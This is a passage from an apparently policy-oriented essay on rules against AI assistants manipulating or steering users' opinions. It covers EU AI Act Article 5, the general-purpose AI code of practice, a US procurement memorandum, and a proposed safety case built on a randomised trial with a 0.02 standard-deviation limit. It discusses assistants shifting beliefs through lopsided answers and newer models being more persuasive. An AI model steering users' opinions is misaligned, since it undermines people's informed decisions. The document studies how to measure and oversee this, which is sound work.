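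**The EU AI Act.** Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To prove a breach, a regulator has to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Intent isn't essential, since distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect.

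The Act refers to decisions people wouldn't otherwise have taken, which implies a comparison with a baseline, so a randomised trial would be excellent evidence. But the Act doesn't require a trial, and the relevant outcome is a decision, such as a purchase or a vote. An assistant that gave honest but slightly lopsided answers about immigration would almost certainly be legal under this article, however many opinions it shifted.

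The Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is broader. Developers who sign it agree to assess four risks from their most capable models, including harmful manipulation. The definition covers distorting the beliefs, as well as the behaviour, of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must test their models and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, which is similar to fixing a limit. But each developer sets its own level and chooses its own tests. An experiment on people like the one by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind could count, but so could a set of automated questions. The tests also mainly concern what a model could do if misused, so a developer could pass or fail them without learning whether its product steers anyone in ordinary use.

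**US federal procurement.** Vought's memorandum requires models to be neutral and truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. Agencies must ask every vendor for material that includes user guidance and a way to report biased answers, but not test results. Bias tests are optional, and the memorandum gives pairs of political prompts as an example but sets no pass mark.

Agencies should make compliance with the rule a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until March 2026 to update their procedures, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the principles to its own purchases. Hickok (2026) objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny, because agencies need to amend them only where practicable. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the government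 renews it.

A company could satisfy all four sets of rules without asking any users what they think. Compliance would be evidence about the company's paperwork, its intentions and perhaps its assistant's outputs. It would not be evidence that the assistant leaves users' opinions where another source would have left them.

### A safety case for "no steering above a stated limit"

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a precise claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can see which evidence supports which step and challenge the weak steps. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them.

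Having a safety case does not guarantee that a system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a safety case. An official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document as a formality. A company that already believes its assistant is neutral could easily make the same mistake.

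A safety case about steering might begin with the claim that using the assistant for six months, compared with using a search engine, moves its adult users' average opinion on each of ten listed policy issues by less than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. The argument could then have six steps.

1. *Outsiders chose the limit and the ten issues before the trial began.* The evidence is a dated public plan.
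2. *All ten intervals lie within the limit, after correction for non-compliance.* The evidence is the trial data, with an independent team repeating the analysis.
3. *The participants resemble the assistant's users.* The company's records can show whether they match in age, country and how often they discuss politics.
4. *No large shifts in opposite directions cancel out.* This needs separate results for left-wing and right-wing users, which doubles the size of the trial if each group has to meet the same limit. Matched prompts and a random sample of live conversations can help to check for slant confined to a few topics, within the limits of the rule of three.
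5. *The search engine doesn't share the assistant's slant.* A third group that reads balanced briefings can test this on a few issues.
6. *The assistant that people use today has the same effect as the one in the trial.* The evidence would be dated system prompts, records of model versions and comparisons of old and new replies. **This is the weakest step.**

Most of the other steps need money and cooperation, and step 5 also needs briefings that both sides accept as fair. Step 6 needs a method that doesn't yet exist. A six-month trial takes most of a year to recruit, run and analyse, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model. Researchers can't assume the new model is harmless, because a newer version of GPT-4o was considerably more persuasive than an older one in Hackenburg's experiments. Comparing the two models' replies would show whether they differ, but Shen and colleagues'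 results suggest that researchers can't reliably infer from those differences how users' beliefs would differ.

The company could limit its claim to the version it tested and the period of the test. That would be honest, but it wouldn't help someone deciding whether to trust the assistant now. The company could instead keep a permanent holdout group and survey a fresh sample after every major update. With a limit of 0.02 and an update every two months, even the ideal trial would need about 650,000 survey responses a year. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many, but each new version would have been in use for weeks before the results came in. The surveys would also measure the combined effect of every version people had used so far.
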